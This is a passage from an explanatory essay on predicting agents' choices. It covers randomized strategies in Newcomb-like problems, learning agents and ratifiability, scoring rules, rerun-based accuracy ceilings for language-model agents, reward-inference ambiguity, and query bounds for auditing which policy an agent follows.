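| Fill it with probability p | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Follow a majority of three simulations | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | 99.98% |

A predictor that runs one simulation fills the box with probability p, and one that runs a great many in effect fills it when p is above one half. Randomizing becomes more profitable as the number of simulations grows. With five simulations, the best p is about 0.994 and the gain is $3.87. With 101, the best p is about 0.70 and the gain is about $287.

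For any fixed p, the predictor is most accurate when it bets on the more likely act, but this rewards agents for being as unpredictable as possible. Against an agent with p = 3/4, a predictor that fills the box with probability p is right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for one that always fills it. But an agent that knows the predictor will fill the box with probability p has a reason to raise p to 1, and if it does, the predictor will always be right. A predictor whose forecasts affect the agent's payoff may therefore do better by giving up some accuracy on agents that randomize.

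### Whether Nozick's rule is fair

Neal calls Nozick's rule against randomizing unmotivated, since people often randomize in games. He thinks leaving the box empty for people who randomize is as odd as leaving it empty for people whose reasoning involves logarithms.

He also shows that randomizing disrupts the usual form of the problem, which requires the predictor to be equally accurate whichever act the agent takes. Suppose half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and predicts each group's more likely act is right 80% of the time, both among agents that end up taking one box and among those that end up taking two.

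But an agent that has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expects it to take one box. The agent is then certain that the predictor will be right if the draw comes out as one box and wrong if it comes out as both. The predictor's overall chance of being right is still 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Neal therefore suggests the weaker condition that nothing the agent knows should change this overall chance.

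An agent that reasons this way also knows that the opaque box is full, so taking both boxes is now worth $1,000 more under evidential decision theory, as it is under causal decision theory. The agent would like to ignore any draw that selects one box. If the predictor foresees that the agent will ignore such draws, p was never 0.8 and the box will be empty. A mixed strategy therefore earns the extra money only if the agent will follow the draw even when it would rather not.

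Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that an agent's decision to randomize by flipping a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if nobody can predict how the coin will land.

One can also answer Neal's comparison with logarithms by distinguishing how an agent thinks from how it behaves. Two agents can behave identically in every situation even if only one of them uses logarithms. But an agent with p = 0.8 behaves differently from one with p = 1, and anyone who watched enough repetitions would notice.

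This defense fits a rule about probabilities better than Nozick's rule, which covers agents that consciously randomize, for example by taking one box only if the next thing they see is blue. In practice, a predictor that estimates p by sampling also can't reliably tell 0.9999 from 1, since an agent with p = 0.9999 would take one box in all of 1,000 simulations about 90% of the time. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* objected that no agent can guarantee p = 1, since it might die before choosing. Another commenter proposed a cutoff of 99.95%, which would limit the gain from randomizing to 50 cents.

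A sampling predictor can get much the same effect as Nozick's rule by running n simulations and filling the box only if all of them take one box. The payoff is then

u(p) = 1,000,000pⁿ + 1,000(1 − p)

This is a straight line when n is 1 and curves upward when n is larger, so the highest point is at one end. Since always taking one box earns $1,000,000 and always taking both earns $1,000, the agent's best policy is p = 1. This rule treats nearly identical agents nearly identically and doesn't depend on whether they randomize consciously.

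The rule the agent expects matters more for predicting it than which rule is fair. An agent that expects Nozick's rule has a strong reason not to randomize, while one that expects the predictor to bet on the more likely act has a reason to keep p just above one half.

### An agent that may be a simulation

Neal doubts that anyone could predict people's choices with near-perfect accuracy without simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so someone making the choice couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated. He also assumes that a simulated person would want the real one to get the money.

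With one simulation, the agent has an even chance of being real. If it is real, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, a gain of $1,000,000 for the real person. The average effect is

−1,000 × 1/2 + 1,000,000 × 1/2 = $499,500

Even causal decision theory therefore recommends taking one box.

Neal considers running several simulations because a single one might be unreliable. A predictor can't measure a brain perfectly, and a choice might depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Running several simulations with different random details and predicting the majority choice would be more reliable.

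With three simulations, the agent has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. A simulated agent's choice affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The average advantage of taking one box is therefore

−1,000 × 1/4 + 1,000,000 × 3/4 × 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same condition as before. At p ≈ 0.99983, the agent has no reason to regret either result of its draw. If it considered a higher p, taking both boxes would look better, and if a slightly lower one, taking one box would, so in both cases it has a reason to return to 0.99983.

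Always taking both boxes is also stable. If the agent expects all its other versions to do so, its own choice can't change the majority, so it has no reason to take one box. The agent's reasoning therefore has two stable outcomes, with payoffs of about $1,000,000 and $1,000. To predict which one it will reach, the predictor needs to know how the agent expects its other versions to choose.

Neal uses the 8 cents to argue that real and simulated people aren't simply one person who must always make the same choice, since they can benefit from choosing differently. The amount is far too small to matter to most agents, but it also has little effect on the prediction, because any agent that comes within $1 of the best payoff must take one box at least 99.92% of the time. If the predictor instead bets on the more likely act, the same $1 tolerance leaves the agent's choice almost completely open.

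The calculation assumes that every version of the agent uses the same p and draws independently. Neal acknowledges that simulated people might also differ in how they reason about the decision but does not analyze that case.

### What a learning agent settles on

The agents discussed so far work out what to do from a description of the problem. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that instead learn from experience, in environments that respond to their policies (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021).

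In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a self-driving car test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may do better in the tests. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that they are careful and cut them off. So the benefit of driving carefully on one day differs from the benefit of a policy of driving carefully.

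The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs and fills the opaque box with probability p. For an agent whose policy is to take one box with probability p, the average rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is p = 1, which earns 10. But an agent with this policy would earn 15 whenever it took both boxes, because the opaque box would be full.

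Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest value available, given that the agent has that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, because taking both would be worth 5 more. Always taking both boxes passes, although it earns only 5.

They prove that if a learning agent estimates the value of each action, increasingly takes the one with the highest estimate, and ends up with accurate estimates, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. This is because an agent that kept taking a worse action would eventually estimate that action's value as lower and change its policy.

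The same reasoning applies to all four responses in the table. For any given p, the probability that the opaque box is full is fixed, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, whatever the predictor's rule. An agent that had learned in this way would take both boxes, although someone who knew only that it had learned to maximize its reward might expect it to take one.

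A learner that stops trying one of the actions can settle on other policies. Its estimate for the neglected action may stay wrong, so the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes have equal value. An agent that happens to take one box every time could do so indefinitely without learning that taking both would earn more. Predicting where a learner will settle therefore requires knowing how long it keeps exploring.

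The best policy may even require taking a worse action about half the time. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that takes action A with probability p earns 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² from A and −100(p − 1/2)² from B. The value of the policy is

p − 100(p − 1/2)²

This reaches its maximum of 0.5025 at p = 0.505. But A is always worth 1 more than B, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take A every time, which earns −24.

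Ratifiability may also leave several policies to choose from. Suppose two copies of an agent independently pick A or B, earning 2 each if both pick A, 1 each if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. The strongly ratifiable policies are always picking A, always picking B, and picking A with probability 1/3, with expected values of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. To predict which policy the agent will follow, the predictor must then consider where the agent starts and how it learns, much as it would for a training method that can reach several perfect solutions.

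### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to visit tomorrow, based on a prediction of what you will do, and you die if you are in that city.

In Bell and colleagues' version, survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0. Death predicts your policy but can't foresee your draw. If you stay in Damascus with probability p, Death goes there with the same probability. Staying is therefore worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p, which gives your policy a value of

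p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

The value is highest at p = 1/2, where you have an even chance of survival. Always choosing the same city guarantees death.

At p = 1/2, both cities are worth 5, so the even mix is strongly ratifiable. But these values give you no reason to keep mixing evenly, since for any single choice you expect the same result from either city. The courier with two equally good bridges can always use the north bridge without losing anything. A traveler who always breaks this tie in favor of Damascus, however, will die, because Death responds to the traveler's policy, which includes how the traveler breaks ties.

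This prevents some common learning programs from settling on the best policy. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes tries another. (This ε is the chance of exploring, not the predictor's tolerance.) If two actions have equal estimates, it still picks one of them as the action it usually takes.

Suppose the learner explores 10% of the time and currently favors Damascus:

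1. It goes to Damascus 90% of the time, and so does Death. Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo is worth 9.
2. The learner's estimates gradually approach these values until Aleppo looks better.
3. It starts going to Aleppo 90% of the time. Death responds, and Aleppo is now worth 1 and Damascus 9.
4. The estimates reverse again, and so does the learner's preference.

The learner earns an average of 1.8 while it favors either city, compared with 5 for an even mix. If it explores less, it earns even less. Since only the even mix is strongly ratifiable, a learner that gradually reduces its exploration but never stops exploring can't settle on any policy.

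Bell and colleagues point out that action frequencies may settle even if policies don't. The learner could spend about half its days in each city over a long period while strongly favoring one of them on any day. Someone who could read its current estimates would predict its next move correctly 90% of the time, while someone who saw only the totals might think it was tossing a coin.

Other learners turn their estimates into probabilities, using the same kind of formula that language models use to choose tokens. Equal estimates can then produce an even mix. If such a learner goes to Damascus slightly too often, Aleppo becomes more valuable, which pushes the probabilities back toward one half. Bell and colleagues report that some learners find the best policy in a similar case, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

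But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which only an equal mix of them is strongly ratifiable, and a learner close to that mix tends to move away from it. They proved that, under certain conditions on how it learns, such an agent almost surely never settles on a policy. A predictor therefore can't assume that an agent has reached a ratifiable policy just because one exists.

### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

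In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives money away, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who can use predictions to make money from a buyer who follows causal decision theory. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box it predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. The prediction is right 75% of the time.

Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has only a 25% chance of containing money, so buying one loses an average of 25 cents:

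0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Evidential decision theory recommends buying nothing, but causal decision theory recommends buying a box:

1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to the seller having predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. They add up to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted that the buyer would take it, so the probability is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, it is p₀ + p₁.
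3. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more.
4. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

After paying, the buyer realizes that the chosen box is probably empty and regrets the purchase. A buyer who knows this in advance will accept a guaranteed loss. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, the buyer pays to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents on Tuesday. The buyer could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

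The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose the prediction of which box the buyer takes is right 55% of the time and the seller puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, while the seller earns an average of

$1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055

People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

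A buyer who chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict has an even chance of finding the money, and gains an average of 50 cents. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin. If one box looks better, the theory recommends buying that one, and if they look equally good, tossing the coin is no better than picking either. If a buyer follows the theory and breaks ties in alphabetical order, a seller who knows this can therefore still predict the choice and exploit the buyer.

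Even a buyer who always tosses a coin to break ties can lose. If box 1 always contained an extra cent, the buyer might not be indifferent, so the tie-breaking rule might never apply. The seller could also empty both boxes on seeing the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose $1, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory would not toss it, and the original scheme would work again.

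Predicting whether the buyer will randomize is less effective for the seller than observing it. If the seller leaves both boxes empty when expecting the buyer to randomize, a buyer who thinks they are probably empty will buy neither. The seller can avoid this problem only with a more complicated scheme.

Some versions of causal decision theory require a choice to be ratifiable. Without a coin, none of the buyer's options is. A buyer who is sure to take one box should expect the money to be in the other, and a buyer who is sure to refuse should expect money in both. With an unpredictable coin, the even mix is ratifiable and earns money. If the seller leaves both boxes empty for buyers who randomize, there is again no ratifiable option. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, but this seller's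 response is discontinuous, because it changes abruptly with any randomizing at all.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that causal decision theory needs substantial changes. They suggest, among other things, that the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favorable to it. This buyer would refuse both of the seller's boxes but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A defender of causal decision theory could instead say that an agent must be unpredictable to follow the theory properly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory, because then a deterministic program whose code the seller can read could never follow the theory.

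### Randomness that a predictor can reproduce

Strategies like tossing a coin work only if the predictor can't foresee the result. Computers often use a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence determined entirely by a seed. A sufficiently capable predictor could reproduce that sequence, so the strategy in *Cheating Omega* requires a hardware source of randomness. This can be a quantum measurement or any other physical process whose results the predictor can't foresee.

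If the predictor can foresee every draw, it fills the opaque box exactly when the agent is going to take one box. The agent then gets $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 with probability 1 − p, for an average of

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This is the same as when the predictor fills the box with probability p, so p = 1 is again the best policy, but the predictor is now always right. Whether an agent counts as random here therefore depends on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues assume a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities from its code but not the result of each draw. A predictor that also had the random number generator's seed and state would know the results too.

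People can randomize in a similar way without a computer. Neal's example is someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person probably doesn't know whether the sum is even before adding up the digits, but anyone with the number can work it out.

In October 2026, researchers reconstructed some famous arbitrary numbers by finding what had generated them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that a US standard for digital signatures adopted in 2000 relies on elliptic curves. The standard lists a seed for each curve, from which part of the curve's equation is calculated. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had generated them from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise."

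The story was wrong. According to Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the seeds came from drand48, a standard pseudorandom generator, which someone had started with the current time in seconds. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected any that didn't produce a suitable curve. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program to check the result:

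| Curve | When the generator started (UTC) | Candidate used | Earlier candidates that passed the known tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

Someone who knew the generator, the starting times and the known tests could have correctly predicted three of these five curves by guessing that the NSA had used the first candidate to pass. Valsorda couldn't explain why the NSA had skipped the first passing candidate for the other two. He suggests that a bug may have rejected good candidates, or that the tests may have used up some of the generator's output.

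Knowing the generator greatly reduces the number of possibilities. A 20-byte seed can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, or about 10⁴⁸, but the seconds in 1997 and 1998 provide only about 63 million possible starting times. Valsorda allows for any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each starting time, which gives about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits of freedom.

This also bears on some people's suspicion that the NSA searched for seeds that produced curves with a secret weakness. Valsorda describes one hypothetical method that would have needed 70 bits of freedom, far more than the generator allowed even if the NSA could have chosen the starting time.

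But reconstructing a pick is easier than predicting it. The researchers already had the published seeds, so they could tell when they had found the right generator and starting time. Someone in 1996 who knew that the NSA would use drand48, but not the starting time, would still have had to consider about 63 million possible times over the following two years.

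## Scoring predictions and auditing agents

A predictor who guesses an agent's next action correctly half the time may be doing badly or may be doing as well as anyone could. To tell which, we need a score that suits the kind of prediction and an estimate of the best possible score.

Suppose a cleaning robot can start its round in any of ten rooms. Rooms A, B and C are equally good places to start, and the other seven are much worse. Each morning the robot makes a fresh random draw, starting in A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2.

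### Three kinds of score

When each prediction names a single action, the natural score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that are correct. Naming A every morning gives a hit rate of 50%. Naming rooms at random, in the same proportions as the robot chooses them, gives only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%.

Scoring a prediction that names a set of actions requires both its coverage (how often the agent's action falls inside the set) and the size of the set.

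| Predicted set | Coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 |
| A or B | 80% | 2 |
| A, B or C | 100% | 3 |
| Any of the ten rooms | 100% | 10 |

The last prediction has perfect coverage and is worthless. The one above it needs only the assumption that the robot optimizes.

For probabilities, the usual choice is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. It is easier to read as a loss in bits, −log₂ q, where q is that probability. Giving the actual outcome a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and giving it one quarter costs 2. These are the average losses for five forecasts of the robot's starting room:

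| Forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 10% for each of the ten rooms | 3.32 bits |
| One third each for A, B and C | 1.58 bits |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 1.49 bits |
| 90%, 5% and 5% | 2.24 bits |
| 100% for A | Infinite |

The assumption that the robot optimizes therefore reduces the prediction loss by 1.74 bits, and learning its exact probabilities reduces it by only another 0.10. The remaining 1.49 bits come from the robot's randomness, so only someone who could foresee the random draw could avoid them.

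The last three forecasts all favor A, so they have the same hit rate, but the forecaster who gives A 90% scores worse than one who splits the probability evenly. A predictor can avoid an infinite loss by reserving a little probability for supposedly excluded actions. Reserving 1% for the seven bad rooms adds about 0.015 bits to the loss each morning.

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines a score as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities, and only by doing so. The logarithmic score passes because reporting q when the truth is p adds an average loss of

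Σ p log₂(p/q)

This is the KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. For the 90% forecast it is 0.75 bits.

The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, is also strictly proper. But *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. For example, a forecast of 60%, 39% and 1% for the robot's three rooms is slightly better than one of 70%, 15% and 15% by the Brier score (0.674 against 0.685, where lower is better) but much worse by the logarithmic score (2.10 bits against 1.63). The logarithmic score heavily penalizes the first forecast for giving only 1% to a room that the robot uses one morning in five. Knowing that an agent is an optimizer mainly helps a predictor rule out actions, so a score that heavily penalizes wrongly ruling them out is appropriate.

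*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the logarithmic scores for independent events add up to the score for the whole sequence. The same holds for dependent events if the forecaster takes earlier results into account. Suppose a courier tosses a fair coin on each of ten calm mornings to choose a bridge. A forecaster loses 10 bits over the ten mornings. If the courier instead tosses once and then keeps to the same bridge, a forecaster who knows about the habit loses only 1 bit, while one who says "fifty-fifty" every morning still loses 10.

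### Estimating the ceiling by rerunning the agent

A predictor that can't foresee the robot's random draws can name its starting room correctly at most 50% of the time, so a 50% hit rate should count as a perfect score. Someone who doesn't know the robot's probabilities can estimate this limit by returning the robot to the same state many times and counting how often it makes its most common choice.

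Another statistic is self-agreement, the chance that two reruns match, which is 38% for the robot. It is easy to mistake for the ceiling, but it is usually lower. For any set of probabilities,

Σ p² ≤ largest p ≤ √(Σ p²)

For the robot, these values are 0.38, 0.5 and 0.62. A predictor can score higher than the agent's self-agreement because always predicting the agent's most frequent choice works better than imitating its variation.

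The difference matters in studies of people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had language models predict how 1,052 American adults answered survey questions. The researchers also asked the same people again two weeks later:

| Method | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
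| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Best model, trained on interviews and surveys | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic simulation looks less respectable when compared with giving everyone the same answer. The best model matches people's answers almost as often as people repeat them on a retest, but a perfect predictor could do better. Suppose every question had two answers, and everyone gave their usual one with the same probability, independently each time. If people repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, that probability would be 88%, and a perfect predictor would be right that often. Real retests are less tidy, since people may remember their first answer or change their minds.

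In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four language-model agents ten times on each of 200 questions. The agents could search for documents, read them and give an answer. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2.

Ten runs are too few to locate the ceiling for any one question. With k independent runs, Mehta bounds the error in the share of the most common answer, with 95% confidence, by

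√( ln(2/0.05) / 2k )

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in an action's observed share at 0.43 for 10 runs, 0.30 for 20 and 0.05 for 738. The bound is cautious, since the standard error for an action with a true share of one half is already 0.05 at 100 runs. But the most common action in a small sample is often ahead partly by luck, so its observed share tends to be too high. With two runs, that share is always at least 50%, even if the agent almost never repeats itself. To avoid this bias, a predictor can use half the runs to find the most common action and the other half to measure how often it occurs.

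The runs also have to be independent. Mehta's agents used tools that earlier runs couldn't affect. If one run changes a database that the next run reads, or leaves results in a chess engine's memory, the agent doesn't start the next run in the same state.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on what one is predicting. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that agents on identical reruns scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. Their written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Tool inputs were 28% less consistent under vague instructions than under structured ones, a larger effect than the choice of model.

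Runs may disagree because the agent can't identify the best option, so disagreement doesn't prove that the agent faced a tie. In Mehta's study, the agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they produced four or more. Much of this gap reflects how hard the questions were.

An agent can choose the same action on every rerun and still be hard to predict in advance. Suppose a factory makes 100 robots that never randomize. Fifty always start in room A, thirty in B and twenty in C, depending on the random seed used in training. Someone who has never watched a particular robot can do no better than guess A, which is right 50% of the time. Rerunning one robot measures its randomness but not the predictor's ignorance of its fixed tie-breaking rule. To include that ignorance, the predictor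 has to sample other robots from the same factory. Observing the robot itself once removes the uncertainty, but observing a robot that draws a new room at random each morning would reveal nothing about its next draw.

### What a pick reveals about goals

Someone who sees a robot start in A every morning may conclude that it likes A. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward function an agent optimizes from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a central problem they called degeneracy: many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because every action is then tied for best.

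*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures this ambiguity by the volume of reward functions that still fit the evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the courier is a strict optimizer but not how many points each crossing earns on a calm morning, and treats the three values as independent, uniform draws from 0 to 1:

| What the courier does on calm mornings | Share of reward functions left |
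|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | 100% |
| Takes the north bridge once | 33% |
| Takes the north bridge 100 times | 33% |
| Also takes the south bridge when the north one is closed | 17% |
| Takes either bridge when both are open | 0%, since only exact ties fit |

If a courier crosses the same one of two bridges 100 times, the last 99 crossings don't help an observer tell a habit from a preference. The observer learns more by changing the available options. If the courier instead uses both bridges, the observer can infer that they are tied, because a strict optimizer would never take the worse one.

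Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If an agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, its policy reveals which policies are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that if the agent may leave out some of its optimal actions, even unlimited observation isn't guaranteed to reveal which policies are optimal.

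An observer who knows all of an agent's optimal actions usually can't tell how the agent ranks the others. If the agent can choose A, B or C and only A is optimal, the observer doesn't know whether it would take B or C if A became unavailable. But if A and B are both optimal and C is not, the observer knows the whole ranking.

Some methods of choosing among the possible reward functions treat arbitrary picks as preferences. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They also favored rewards that are zero in most situations, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. These rules can help train a program to act like the courier. But if the courier uses the north bridge out of habit, the first rule will favor a reward function under which that bridge is much better. An observer who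 relied on that function would expect the courier to pay a toll to keep using the bridge, and would probably be wrong.

Other methods assume that the agent makes mistakes, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how reliably the agent takes better actions. If β is 1, the cleaning robot's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 imply that A is worth ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 more than B, and B 0.41 more than C. Skalse and colleagues show that such behavior is more informative than perfect optimization, since how often the agent takes each action reveals differences in value. But the robot in the example values all three rooms equally, so these methods would infer preferences it doesn't have.

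The small-improvement test can distinguish the two explanations. If starting in C earns an extra 0.1, an agent that follows the formula will start there 21.6% of the time instead of 20%, while a previously indifferent strict optimizer will start there every morning. Without such a test, one can't safely infer a motive from a choice. In the donation experiment, for example, inferring people's favorite charities from key presses that didn't affect the money would have been little better than guessing.

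Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward function doesn't matter if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early result of this kind by Abbeel and Ng, who showed that an observer can learn to imitate an agent without identifying its reward.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose that during a flood, parcels carried over the north bridge are equally likely to arrive dry or wet, and the crossing is worth 8 points on average. The courier might earn 8 points either way, or 16 for a dry parcel and nothing for a wet one, and both reward schemes explain the same crossings. If the city then roofs the bridge, so that parcels always stay dry, and opens a tunnel worth 12 points, the courier will take the tunnel under the first scheme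 and the bridge under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the inferred reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever an action's consequences have changed. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do for the parcels. Watching the agent in several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ in the right way, what an observer learns will transfer to new environments even if the reward remains partly unknown.

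A predictor can also keep every explanation that fits the data and rule out an action only if it is worse than another action under all of them. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, the observed data show only that the second treatment's advantage over the first is between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the predictor can't rule out either treatment. Choosing a single explanation would have given a definite answer, but the predictor would have had no good reason to trust it.

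### How many queries an audit needs

In June 2026, Shihab and colleagues proved a limit on how much an auditor can learn about which of many near-optimal policies an agent follows. The proof assumes that the auditor can choose any situation and learn exactly what the agent would do there.

Suppose there are M equally good policies and the agent is equally likely to follow any of them. Suppose also that in any one situation, at most b of the policies act differently from the rest. The auditor's chance of success after n queries follows from counting:

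1. Each query can single out at most b policies, so n queries can single out at most nb. The agent's policy is among these with a probability of at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it.
2. Otherwise, every answer is what all the other policies would have given. At least M − nb policies remain, and a guess among them is right with a probability of at most 1/(M − nb).
3. The total chance of success is therefore at most nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

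For example, a robot might clean 1,000 rooms, going clockwise in all but one, where it goes counterclockwise and cleans just as well. Each possible policy has a different exceptional room, so M is 1,000 and b is 1. After 99 queries, the auditor has at most a 10% chance of identifying the policy. Reaching a 90% chance takes 899 queries.

The limit is severe only because b is small. An eight-by-eight grid of cells has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners. Half begin in each direction, so b is at least 1,716, and the formula allows a success rate of about 50% after a single query. Tracing the route cell by cell, as with the walker, takes 14 queries. The grid has more than three times as many policies as the cleaning example but needs far fewer queries, because each answer eliminates so many policies.

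The right test also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A high hit rate or a large number of queries can't replace testing the situations that matter. If the robot visits all 1,000 rooms equally often, someone who always predicts "clockwise" will be right 99.9% of the time without having identified the policy. If only one room matters, such as a laboratory with delicate equipment, a single query about that room is enough.

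Shihab and colleagues also describe a remedy that designers can apply before an audit. If the designers have an optimal reference policy that they trust, they can subtract a penalty from the agent's score equal to λ times the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the reference's. The reference has the highest possible unpenalized score and a penalty of zero, so the occupancy measure of any agent within α of the best penalized score must be within α/λ of the reference's.

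The researchers checked this on a six-by-six grid with 252 shortest routes, using an α of 0.01:

| Penalty λ | Routes still allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1 |

Like the penalties used in training language models, a penalty for distance from a known reference policy makes the outcome of a tie easier to predict. Rewarding randomness wouldn't break a tie between two policies that never randomize. Designers need good reason to trust the reference policy and, in large tasks, a reliable way to estimate the distance from it.

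The penalty is weak in rare situations because occupancy measures give them little weight. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.10, the cleaning robot could depart from the reference in up to 100 of its 1,000 rooms. Ruling out a departure in even one room would require λ to be above 10.

### A checklist of errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The predictor has the wrong objective or the wrong list of options | The agent often acts outside the predicted set |
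| The tolerance is too wide | Coverage is near 100%, but the set contains almost everything the agent could do |
| The forecasts are overconfident | The hit rate is at the ceiling, but the logarithmic loss is worse than for an even split |
| The predictor takes the agent's randomness for a flaw in the method | The hit rate stops improving at the share of the agent's most common action |
| The predictor takes a fixed habit for randomness | Reruns always agree, but the forecasts still say "fifty-fifty" |
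| The reruns are not independent | The results change when the agent restarts from a clean state each time |
| The predictor reads a motive into a pick | A tiny bonus, or a change in the order of the options, reverses the agent's choice |
| A good average conceals ignorance of a rare case | The hit rate is high, but few of the tests covered the situation that matters |
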